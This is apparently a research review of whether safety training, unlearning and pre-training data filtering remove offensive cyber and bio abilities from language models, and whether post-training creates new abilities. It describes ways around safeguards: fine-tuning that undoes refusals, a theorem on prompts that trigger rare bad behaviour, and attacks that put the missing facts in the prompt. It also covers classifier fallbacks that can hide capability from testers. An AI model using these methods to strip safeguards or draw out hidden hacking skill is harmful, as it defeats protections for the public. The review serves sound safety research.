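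That software works in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and flags traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then reviews the flagged conversation, and its output and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. There are exceptions; for example, anyone may use Fable to look for flaws in source code.

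During Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, the classifiers fired consistently, so Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 and Anthropic didn't report separate scores for it. Mythos, with safeguards off, built complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. An outside tester with access only to Fable would in effect be measuring Opus 4.8. They might conclude that the new model was no better at hacking than the old one, which would be accurate for the product even though its weights are more capable. This mistake is easier to make with a fallback to Opus 4.8 than with a refusal, because a fallback can look like lack of skill.

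Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless work. The arrangement also depends on keeping the weights private, because anyone with a copy could run the model without the probe or the classifier. Developers of open-weight models can't use it, so any protection they want to last has to be in the weights.

### Why a trained refusal can be shallow

Refusal training may leave the ability to attack intact because its objective has no term for what the model would write if it had begun to help. Fine-tuning on polite refusals makes those refusals more probable and, since the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, makes other replies less probable.

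Suppose that before safety training a model starts to help with a certain request 60 per cent of the time, and that 30 per cent of those answers contain working code. It then produces working code 18 per cent of the time. If refusal training cuts the rate of helping to 0.1 per cent, working code appears in only 3 replies out of 10,000, and the skill seems to a tester to be gone. But the training was not designed to change the 30 per cent success rate, so anything that gets the model to start helping again, whether a change of wording or a little more training, brings back nearly all of the skill. In a real model both rates depend on the same weights, so the success rate may drift as the rate of helping falls, but there is no particular reason for it to collapse.

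Results with later training fit this account. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises a series of studies in which people with access to the weights undid safety measures within several hundred steps of further training, and often fewer. (A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text.) Some did so without hostile intent. Companies routinely train open-weight models on their own documents, which can remove the original developer's safeguards. A few hundred steps on unrelated documents are too few to teach a model a difficult subject, so the models must have kept most of the knowledge they had stopped showing.

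### A theorem about rare behaviour

Today's training doesn't make refusal reliable. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, more thorough training can't make it reliable either if any possibility of the unwanted behaviour remains.

They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as harmlessness, and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

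$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the share of the bad component before the model has read a prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. A prompt $s$ changes the shares, because the model continues in the manner of whichever component was more likely to have written $s$. The odds in favour of the bad component become

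$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The proof needs two assumptions about the bad component. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt, so it never reforms. It must also remain distinguishable from the good component: each further sentence of its own text must raise the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ by more than some fixed amount $\beta$ on average. After *n* such sentences the odds have grown by a factor of roughly $e^{\beta n}$. Since $\alpha$ is fixed and this factor grows exponentially, a long enough prompt always wins. Wolf and colleagues show that some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$, within

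$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. What makes this discouraging for developers is the logarithm. Take $\alpha$ = one in a billion, $\beta$ = 5 and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, where the first two values are within the ranges the team estimated from real models. The formula gives about 4.9 sentences. If better training made the behaviour another thousand times rarer, the attacker would need 6.3. Generating 1,000 replies to every prompt and showing only the best-behaved one would have the same effect as that extra training, again adding about 1.4 sentences.

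Other defences do somewhat better. A fixed instruction at the start of every session lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by an amount proportional to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals stay in its context and count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs more total text than in a single prompt.

The team tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, using political and personality traits such as agreeableness. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in. The chat model began to behave like the stand-in after about three sentences, close to the prediction. They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. Preference training may therefore make a behaviour rarer but easier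 to trigger. In the main term of the formula, a fivefold rise in $\beta$ would cancel a fall in $\alpha$ from one in a hundred to one in ten billion. The team leaves this as a conjecture, and two traits in one model family are weak evidence for it.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. A language model may not contain a coherent component that behaves badly under every prompt, even though it gives at least a tiny probability to any sentence. If training removed that component completely, $\alpha$ would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and an attacker still has to find it. Finally, the theorem assumes that no filter checks the model's input, and a filter should be able to spot a prompt made up of typical bad behaviour fairly easily.

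The scores describe how each sentence reads, so they may not distinguish an exploit that works from one that fails. The bad component might be willing to attack but bad at it. Prompting such a model would bring back attempts at hacking, with whatever skill its training had given it. The theorem is therefore an argument that training alone can't reliably remove willingness, and it has no bearing on how much ability the model has. But if the model does have the ability, an attacker only needs to restore its willingness.

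### Deleting knowledge after training

Developers who can't make refusal reliable might instead try unlearning, which aims to delete the underlying knowledge so that it can't be recovered.

Circuit breaking, a leading method, uses harmless text and text on the unwanted subject. Training keeps the model's activations on the harmless text unchanged and pushes its activations on the unwanted text in unrelated directions, which should disrupt how the model processes that subject. Some researchers add latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the activations to provoke the unwanted output and train the model to resist.

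Researchers usually measure the result of unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. It has biology and cybersecurity sections. A low score is supposed to mean that the knowledge is gone, but a model can beat random guessing without that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Their own unfiltered model, which had learned some biology, scored only about 50 per cent. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

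Even a perfect set of multiple-choice questions would leave out most of the skill of hacking. A model could know what a type of flaw is and never find one in a real program, or forget the flaw's name and still notice that a program reads past the end of a list. A lower score on the cyber questions after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the model has become worse at attacking anything.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran an experiment that distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. They compared models that had learned the biology and then gone through circuit breaking with models that had never seen most of it, because the team had filtered it out of their pre-training data. At first, both kinds did badly on the biology questions. The team then trained both on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered, but the filtered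 models didn't improve. Since both trained on the same articles, the circuit-broken models can't have learned the biology from them and must have kept it through circuit breaking.

The team also tried to overwrite the knowledge by having another model rewrite biology papers with false information and mixing the results into the last phase of pre-training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and sometimes the filtered models' scores went up. The team suspects that biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions, and that scattered falsehoods don't form a coherent false belief.

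### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the pre-training data avoids the problem of deleting knowledge from a model, because the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data.

Their filter has two stages. The first counts terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the biology that WMDP covers. More than 90 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of those terms and go straight into the training set. The second stage is a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that checks whether each remaining document is really about the unwanted subject. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, which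 was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On biology questions that did not show the alternative answers, they scored no better than chance. They remained resistant to learning the missing subject even when the team trained them on 305 million tokens of relevant papers for up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pre-training failed after less than a tenth as much training.

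That is a large improvement, but the standard was low. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so a determined group could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its papers and questions, and someone who wanted truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise.

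The filtered models could also use information they had never learned if the team put it in the prompt. Given a paper's abstract, they answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, and filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination of defenses resisted an attack that both trained the model further and put the abstract in the prompt.

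This weakness might even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing facts. Restricting access would then have more effect than it does for a model like Fable, because the weights would contain less of that knowledge.

### Would filtering work for security skills?

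None of these experiments filtered out security text, and there are good reasons to doubt that the biology result would carry over. Earlier attempts to filter toxic and generally harmful text had disappointing results, and the filtered models sometimes resisted certain attacks less well than unfiltered ones. To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering may work for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but fail for tendencies that a model can show without special knowledge, such as rudeness or a readiness to help with anything.

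Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either group. Some of it is precise knowledge, such as how a particular product handles passwords or which old version of a library has a known hole. A filter could plausibly remove much of that. The rest is the ability to read code closely, predict what a computer will do with unexpected input, and keep testing until a flaw turns up. Models learn these skills from ordinary programming. Help Net Security reports that when GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke into Zero Energy, they drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography, and built or repaired their own tools. A filter strict enough to remove all of that would also make a model bad at programming.

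Sorting the training data would also be harder. "Overflow" and "injection" are standard security terms, but they are also common in everyday programming, and a great deal of advice on writing safe code explains how attacks work. If a filter kept that advice, the model could still learn much about attacks from it. Removing the advice might produce a model that writes more vulnerable software, and would deprive defenders of the same knowledge.

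Attackers would probably also find it easier to restore a model's knowledge of security than its knowledge of dangerous biology. Public write-ups of solved security exercises are plentiful, while dangerous biology papers are comparatively scarce. An agent often has access to the program it is attacking, so part of the information it needs is in the prompt, where filtering failed to help. A computer can also check within seconds whether an exploit worked, so a model that programs well enough to succeed occasionally could relearn by trial and error, without reading about attacks. In biology, checking most results requires a laboratory experiment.

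These arguments rest on how the two subjects differ, and an experiment could prove them wrong. A team could train two models from scratch, one with security text and one without, and compare them on exploit tasks and ordinary programming. It could then train both with the same reinforcement learning on vulnerable programs. If the filtered model caught up after a few hundred tasks, most of its hacking skill would have come from general programming, and filtering would offer little protection. If it stayed behind after tens of thousands of tasks while remaining a good programmer, filtering would give developers of open-weight models a safeguard much harder to remove than a trained refusal.

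## Does post-training create abilities or draw out existing ones?

Experiments outside security suggest that post-training can both create abilities and draw out existing ones, depending on the task and the training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics and programming mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. But training has also taught a model to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem almost perfectly after it had consistently failed. In that case, the trainers gave credit for partly correct work, which provides more information than a pass or fail.

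### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The view that post-training adds little was influential among early builders of chat assistants. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called it the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

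To test this, the team fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. Against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the figure was 65 per cent. The model also tended to beat a copy of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples.

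Many of the prompts asked for parenting advice, recipes, travel plans and the like. A large base model's training data already covers these topics well, and human judges tend to favor clear, friendly answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a little training can turn a base model into a pleasant assistant, but it provides very little evidence about whether training can teach a difficult procedure.

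*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested harder skills. It trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, either the general set from *LIMA* or a set from a single task, which was mathematics or multi-step reasoning. The task-specific examples worked far better on their own task, so learning a general assistant style isn't enough to do well on these tasks. This doesn't prove that the model learned any new mathematics, because the 1,000 problems could have drawn out skills it already had, as a few demonstrations did in the password experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues.

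A more limited version of the hypothesis has held up better. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises token-by-token comparisons of base models and their chat versions, which found that much of the difference lay in a narrow set of stylistic tokens. But the paper argues that reasoning abilities may not be as superficial. Most of the later dispute has been about reasoning.

### Base models that catch up

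*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities. It compared base models with their trained versions on the same problems, allowing both many attempts. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions were rewarded for correct answers to problems from two standard collections. The six test sets ranged from fairly easy word problems to AIME, a hard American school competition.

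With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every test set. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started up to about 30 points ahead of their base models but also lost their lead as attempts increased. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, although most of those comparisons started from models that could already follow instructions.

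Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning in the solutions. They checked the hardest word problems the base model had solved, those where fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts were correct. It had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, it had done so for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. The samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the result. In programming, a solution has to pass a whole set of tests, which is almost impossible by luck.

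Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already write those solutions. This is weaker evidence than the sampling, because any particular long answer has a tiny overall probability, even if each token is likely given the ones before it. A base model can therefore assign high probability to each token of a solution and still almost never produce one like it.

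### Why rewards miss the hardest problems

The training method helps to explain these results. Most of the experiments used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times and the trainer compares the attempts with each other. For *G* attempts with rewards $r_i$ of 0 or 1, each attempt gets a weight

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

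where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If every attempt fails, all the weights are zero.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group teaches the model something. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

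$$q = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With 16 attempts per group, a problem that the model solves one time in ten gives a useful signal in about 81 per cent of groups. If the model solves it only one time in a thousand, that falls to 1.6 per cent.

Rare successes get more weight. One success among 16 attempts gets a weight of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half of the attempts succeed. But the model has to produce a rare success by chance first, and most of the learning will come from problems it already solves fairly often.

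This also suggests why a trained model might fail on problems that its base model could solve. If training favours an approach that works on most of the training problems, the model may use an unusual approach less often, even though a few test problems need it. Yue and colleagues found that as training went on, single-attempt scores rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

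They limited their conclusion to current reinforcement learning, and the six algorithms they compared gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, let models solve problems that their base models could not. So the leading evidence that post-training draws out existing abilities also shows that some post-training adds new ones. It is still unclear what a model can learn from its own attempts.

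### Unfamiliar puzzles and longer training

Mathematics may be a poor place to look for new abilities, because base models have seen so much of it. Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks by training two Qwen2.5 base models on GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in six fields. The results varied by task and model size. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model matched its trained version once each had 64 attempts per problem, much as in the earlier study. The 32-billion-parameter base model remained behind its trained version at every number of attempts tested.

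Both trained models also solved more Zebra Puzzles than their base models could with repeated sampling. These are logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out how a set of items fits together. The smaller trained model levelled off at about 32 attempts, while the larger one kept improving across the whole range of attempts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training helped more here because the puzzles are probably rare in pre-training text.

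The rewards were still only right or wrong, so the additional information must have come from the problems. The training set contained Zebra Puzzles, and the team had removed problems that a stronger model failed in all 16 tries or that a weaker model nearly always solved. The remaining problems were hard enough to be useful, but the model could still solve some of them.

But part of the puzzle gain may be due to format. Models trained from the same bases, but mainly on mathematics or science, scored between about 0 and 1 per cent on Zebra Puzzles, compared with 39 and 45 per cent for the GURU models. The test gave partial credit, so random answers would probably earn some points. Scores so close to zero suggest that the other models often failed to finish or to answer in the form the checker expected. If the base models had the same trouble, some of the apparent new ability was learning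 how to submit an answer.

The length of training could matter too. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that long training let a model solve puzzles its base model did poorly on. Cheng and colleagues describe the result as new strategies that the base model couldn't reach even with extensive sampling. Longer training gives a model more chances to find a rare success and build on it. But length can't be the whole explanation, because longer training narrowed the range of problems the models could solve in the study by Yue and colleagues.

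### From no successes to nearly all

In a more controlled experiment, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a task that the starting model could not do at all. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. The factory can remove a colour from the front of the strip, add one to the end, and send the robot down different routes. They invented a written language for these factories and explained it in the prompt. They also designed new problems, so no model could have memorised the solutions.

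In one family of problems, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these problems, with 128 attempts at each. If that covers all 100 test problems, it failed 12,800 times, which puts its average success rate below roughly one in 4,000.

Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as expected from the formula for GRPO. The team then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each factory handled correctly. This helped for about 100 steps, then stalled with fewer than 1 per cent of factories passing every test. But the model had now produced a few complete successes, so the team could return to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the finished model solved every test problem.

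A simplified example shows why partial credit can make such a difference. Suppose a working factory needs five parts, and the model gets each one right 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all five right about once in 3 million attempts, so pass-or-fail training almost never has a success to reward. Partial credit can reward each part separately. If it raises the success rate for each part to 30 per cent, the model builds a working factory about once in 400 attempts. Sun and colleagues used 768 attempts per training step, which at that rate would include about two successes on average.

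Easier problems could have the same effect if they were of the right kind. In another version, the team first trained the model on basic factories and then on factories that detect patterns in the tape. After that, it learned to solve nearly all of the original problems. The team trained a different model on the basic factories and then on ones that treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers. These were about as hard as the pattern factories, but they didn't help. The pattern factories probably worked because finding a pattern is similar to finding a sequence.

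Partial credit doesn't always work. On a harder family of factory problems, the model improved a little on individual test cases but never produced a complete solution. If a necessary part is missing, or the parts interfere with each other, rewarding small improvements may not lead to a working solution.

The successful run is hard to describe as merely drawing out an existing ability, since the model's success rate rose from below one in 4,000 to nearly perfect. But the starting model had already gone through post-training, which can make a model's output less varied, so the original base model might have succeeded occasionally. The evidence that the ability was missing comes from repeated sampling, and giving the model a few worked examples from related problems would have been a useful further check.

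### Combining skills and borrowing from a teacher

New abilities can also come from combining old ones. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. They used 1,000 examples of each of six kinds of problem, covering features such as gravity, a moving container or several objects. The starting model could already solve some of the basic problems, so pass-or-fail rewards were enough. They then tested the model on combinations that had not appeared in training, such as a moving container with gravity. It solved 60 to 70 per cent of them, compared with almost none before training.

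The model learned to combine what the separate exercises had taught it. Sun and colleagues think this worked well because the programs could be combined almost module by module. The model did much worse when a problem needed a different idea. For instance, even after training, it solved almost none of the problems built around starting conditions that make an object repeat the same path for ever. On familiar problems, its score fell from between 70 and 85 per cent at the basic level to below 10 per cent at the hard level.

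A stronger model can also supply missing information. Cai and colleagues used one sparingly, in three rounds of training. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times, to identify those it rarely or never solved. An unnamed teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these. The model was trained on those solutions, then with ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider range of problems chosen to suit its current level.

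The team applied this method to five models and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. On average, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. With plain reinforcement learning it fell by 0.5 points, close to what the earlier work would predict. But the results varied widely. Plain reinforcement learning lowered the score by 18.2 points in one case and raised it by 24.4 in another, where it did better than the method with a teacher. The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

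It is also unclear whether the teacher added an ability. A few dozen worked solutions is about the number researchers use to draw out a skill that a model already has. Some of the starting models also seem to have performed far below their best. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which comes from a line of models built for reasoning, solved only 15.2 per cent of one set of problems at the first attempt, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, solved 49.8 per cent. Perhaps the test cut off long answers. If so, training may have raised some scores by teaching the models to answer more briefly.

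### Agents that use tools

Most of these experiments asked for a single answer, while a security agent works over many turns. The closest general evidence on multi-turn work comes from Zhai and colleagues, who varied both the number of rounds of tool use, *T*, and the number of attempts, *k*.

They used 100 questions of each of three kinds: mathematics questions, answered without tools; comparison questions, where the agent could look up the two things separately; and "bridge" questions, where one search has to build on another. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 comparison and bridge questions, rewarding exactly correct answers. They gave another copy worked examples for the same 200 questions.

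The table shows how many of the 100 bridge questions each model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

| Rounds of search allowed (*T*) | Starting model | Trained on worked examples | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Without searching, the starting model almost always failed, however many attempts it had. One round of searching improved its results enormously, even though the questions were meant to need two. Presumably the model often knew or guessed one of the facts. A second round let it answer nine more questions, and further rounds helped little. In a test without searches, the starting model would have appeared to lack nearly all of this ability.

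The number of mathematics problems the model could solve stayed at 84 after reinforcement learning, while the number of comparison questions rose from 82 to 86 and bridge questions from 77 to 81. With a single attempt at each bridge question, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one, at 33.5 per cent against 36.3 per cent. The two were equal at about four attempts, and the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. This is the reverse of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, and it is what we would expect if training had expanded the model's abilities.

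On the bridge questions that became solvable, the starting model had usually found the right first article but then repeated the original question, picked out the wrong name, or made the second search too specific. The trained model copied the connecting name into its next search. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training shifted the model towards useful strategies "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". The expansion they report therefore came from making a rare combination of familiar steps more common.

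The net gain could easily be due to chance. If each of the six changes (five questions gained, one lost) had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22 per cent of the time. A version saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 questions, only one more than the starting model. The worked examples also changed the mathematics score by five points, although they contained no mathematics.

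The difference between the two kinds of training is clearer. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the model trained on worked examples couldn't, while the reverse was true of only one. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The model trained on worked examples also tried fewer different series of searches, about 15 per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 45 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. A security agent trained only on expert transcripts might similarly learn the experts' usual approach and have few alternatives when it fails.

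Bridge questions are also much simpler than security work. They needed only two steps, each search covered ten paragraphs, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. The study supports testing security agents over many turns, but it is weak evidence for how much training will improve them.

### Why the results differ

Comparisons within a single study are the most useful because they change one thing at a time. Cheng and colleagues found that the same trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage on AIME but kept it on Zebra Puzzles. The difference must come from the tasks, because the training was the same. Exposure in pre-training is a plausible reason. If a base model was trained on thousands of competition solutions, it may already have a workable approach to most new problems, and reinforcement learning can do little except make the model use the right one more often.

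The Manufactoria experiment used the same model and problems throughout and changed only the rewards or the preparatory exercises. The results ranged from complete failure to almost complete success. A failed attempt to teach a skill is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach it, because the trainers may have given the model no way to start learning.

Training has more to build on when a problem breaks down into parts the model sometimes gets right, because it can then reward many small improvements. The bridge questions, the bouncing objects and the colour sequences all had some of this structure. Training had little effect where the solution depended on a single new insight.

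Many security tasks also have separate steps, some of which are easy to check automatically. The checkpoints that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used to grade their agents could serve as partial rewards in training. Based on the general evidence, training on familiar exercises with many published solutions should mostly improve reliability. Training on unfamiliar systems seems more likely to create new abilities, if it gives credit for progress and moves gradually from easier targets to harder ones. An attack that combines known techniques should be easier to learn than one that requires a new kind of technique.

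The choice of *k* also affects the conclusion. In the mathematics results, training looks very valuable at one attempt and slightly harmful at 256. On the bridge questions, a test with one attempt would have shown no improvement. Where two curves don't cross, as with the larger model on AIME, they might have crossed if the researchers had taken more samples.

### What remains in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond the limits of its base model. This argument is hard to refute if any chance of success, however small, counts as an existing ability. But the Manufactoria model probably did gain a new ability by a practical standard that limits the number of attempts.

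Researchers also disagree about a more factual question, which is how far new skills extend. The Manufactoria model mastered one narrow family of problems, and the bouncing-object model struggled when a problem needed a new idea. Neither result shows that reinforcement learning can produce skills general enough for a model to break into systems quite unlike those it trained on. The results don't rule that out either, since both experiments used one small model and at most a few thousand problems.

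Model size may be the largest uncertainty. All of these models had 65 billion parameters or fewer, and those in the reinforcement learning experiments had at most 32 billion. Cheng and colleagues suspect that stronger base models find new approaches more easily during training, because their larger model did better on both AIME and Zebra Puzzles. If that trend continues, frontier models could gain more new abilities from reinforcement learning than these experiments suggest. But a frontier model's pre-training data probably covers more of everything, which would leave less for later training to add.

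## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

Repeated sampling shows what a model can produce. To learn how the model produces it, some researchers compare its internal computation before and after training. In most cases they have examined, training kept many of the components the model already used for the task and changed their strength or connections. This is only weak evidence that post-training draws out existing abilities, because training could also build a new skill from old components.

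### How researchers look inside

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each token. Both add their results to a running set of numbers called the residual stream, and the model computes its next token from the stream's final values. A *circuit* is a small set of these components that accounts for a particular behaviour.

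Researchers find circuits by interfering with components. In ablation, they switch a component off and check whether the behaviour gets worse. In activation patching, they copy a component's output from one run into another. For example, the first prompt might place an apple in box F and a computer in box Q, then end with a question about what box F contains. The second prompt is the same except that the question is about box Q. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first changes the answer from "apple" to "computer", that head carries information about which object to fetch. Researchers can also give two models the same prompt and copy a component's output from one model into the other.

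A simpler method is to train a probe, like the one in Anthropic's cyber safeguards, to read some fact from the model's activations. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, whereas patching can show that a component causes the behaviour.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often plays a part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations *x* as a long list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. One common version is

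$$z = \text{TopK}_k(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. Each feature also corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Adding that direction while the model runs, which is called steering, tests whether the feature affects the output.

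### Wrappers and stronger circuits

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with small artificial models, so they knew what each model could do before fine-tuning. In one task, the model could already count one symbol in a string, and fine-tuning trained it to count another. In some versions, the second symbol's count exceeded the first's by the same number in every training string. The model could then get every training answer right by still counting the first symbol and adding that number.

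Fine-tuning typically produced small adjustments of this kind, which the team called *wrappers*. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could restore the original ability. The team found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple stories. But the team designed the experiments around models that already had some relevant ability, so the results show that fine-tuning tends to reuse an existing ability and give much less evidence about what happens when a model lacks one.

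*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-7B on the box task described above, with seven boxes. The original model got 66 per cent right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82 per cent, although their fine-tuning contained no boxes. The study found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model. Some of these heads work out the position of the right object in the list, and others fetch the object at that position. With every attention head outside this circuit disabled, the arithmetic models scored 72 to 73 per cent.

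When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from an arithmetic model into the original model, the original's score rose to the fine-tuned level. Arithmetic training had therefore improved a step the original model already performed. It had also enlarged the circuit, to 175 heads in the arithmetic models. The researchers argue that the extra heads do the same jobs as the old ones, so they call the change an enhancement. They studied only one task and one family of models.

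### Later evidence for and against

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) found a weakness inherited in the same way. It examined why models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches to the wrong answer. Doing the same with eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

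Most of the base models already followed hints in plain text. In a chat format, they rarely answered correctly in the first place, so there were few correct answers that a hint could change. Fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints was enough to make it follow hints in chat as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Testing only the chat format would therefore have made it look as if assistant training created the weakness.

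Reinforcement learning then made the weakness worse. Hints had a larger effect after the final stage of training than before it in 12 of 13 comparisons between checkpoints. In two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the before and after checkpoints. For hints that suggested an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's susceptibility 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level. So the final stage seems mostly to have changed how strongly the models used a mechanism they already had.

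*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes a similar explanation for reasoning. It steers a base model with directions that induce particular reasoning behaviours, and uses a classifier taken from the trained model to decide when to apply each one. On this account, training teaches the model when to use behaviours it can already produce. That can still be a large part of a skill, because a security agent that knows many techniques can't break into a system if it never picks the right one.

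The early studies mostly used tasks that the models could already do fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematics problem on which the models did badly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning kept most of the components in each circuit, but across three of the tasks the connections between components changed at two to three times the rate of the components. This change in connections is harder to describe as a wrapper, since connecting old components differently can produce a different computation.

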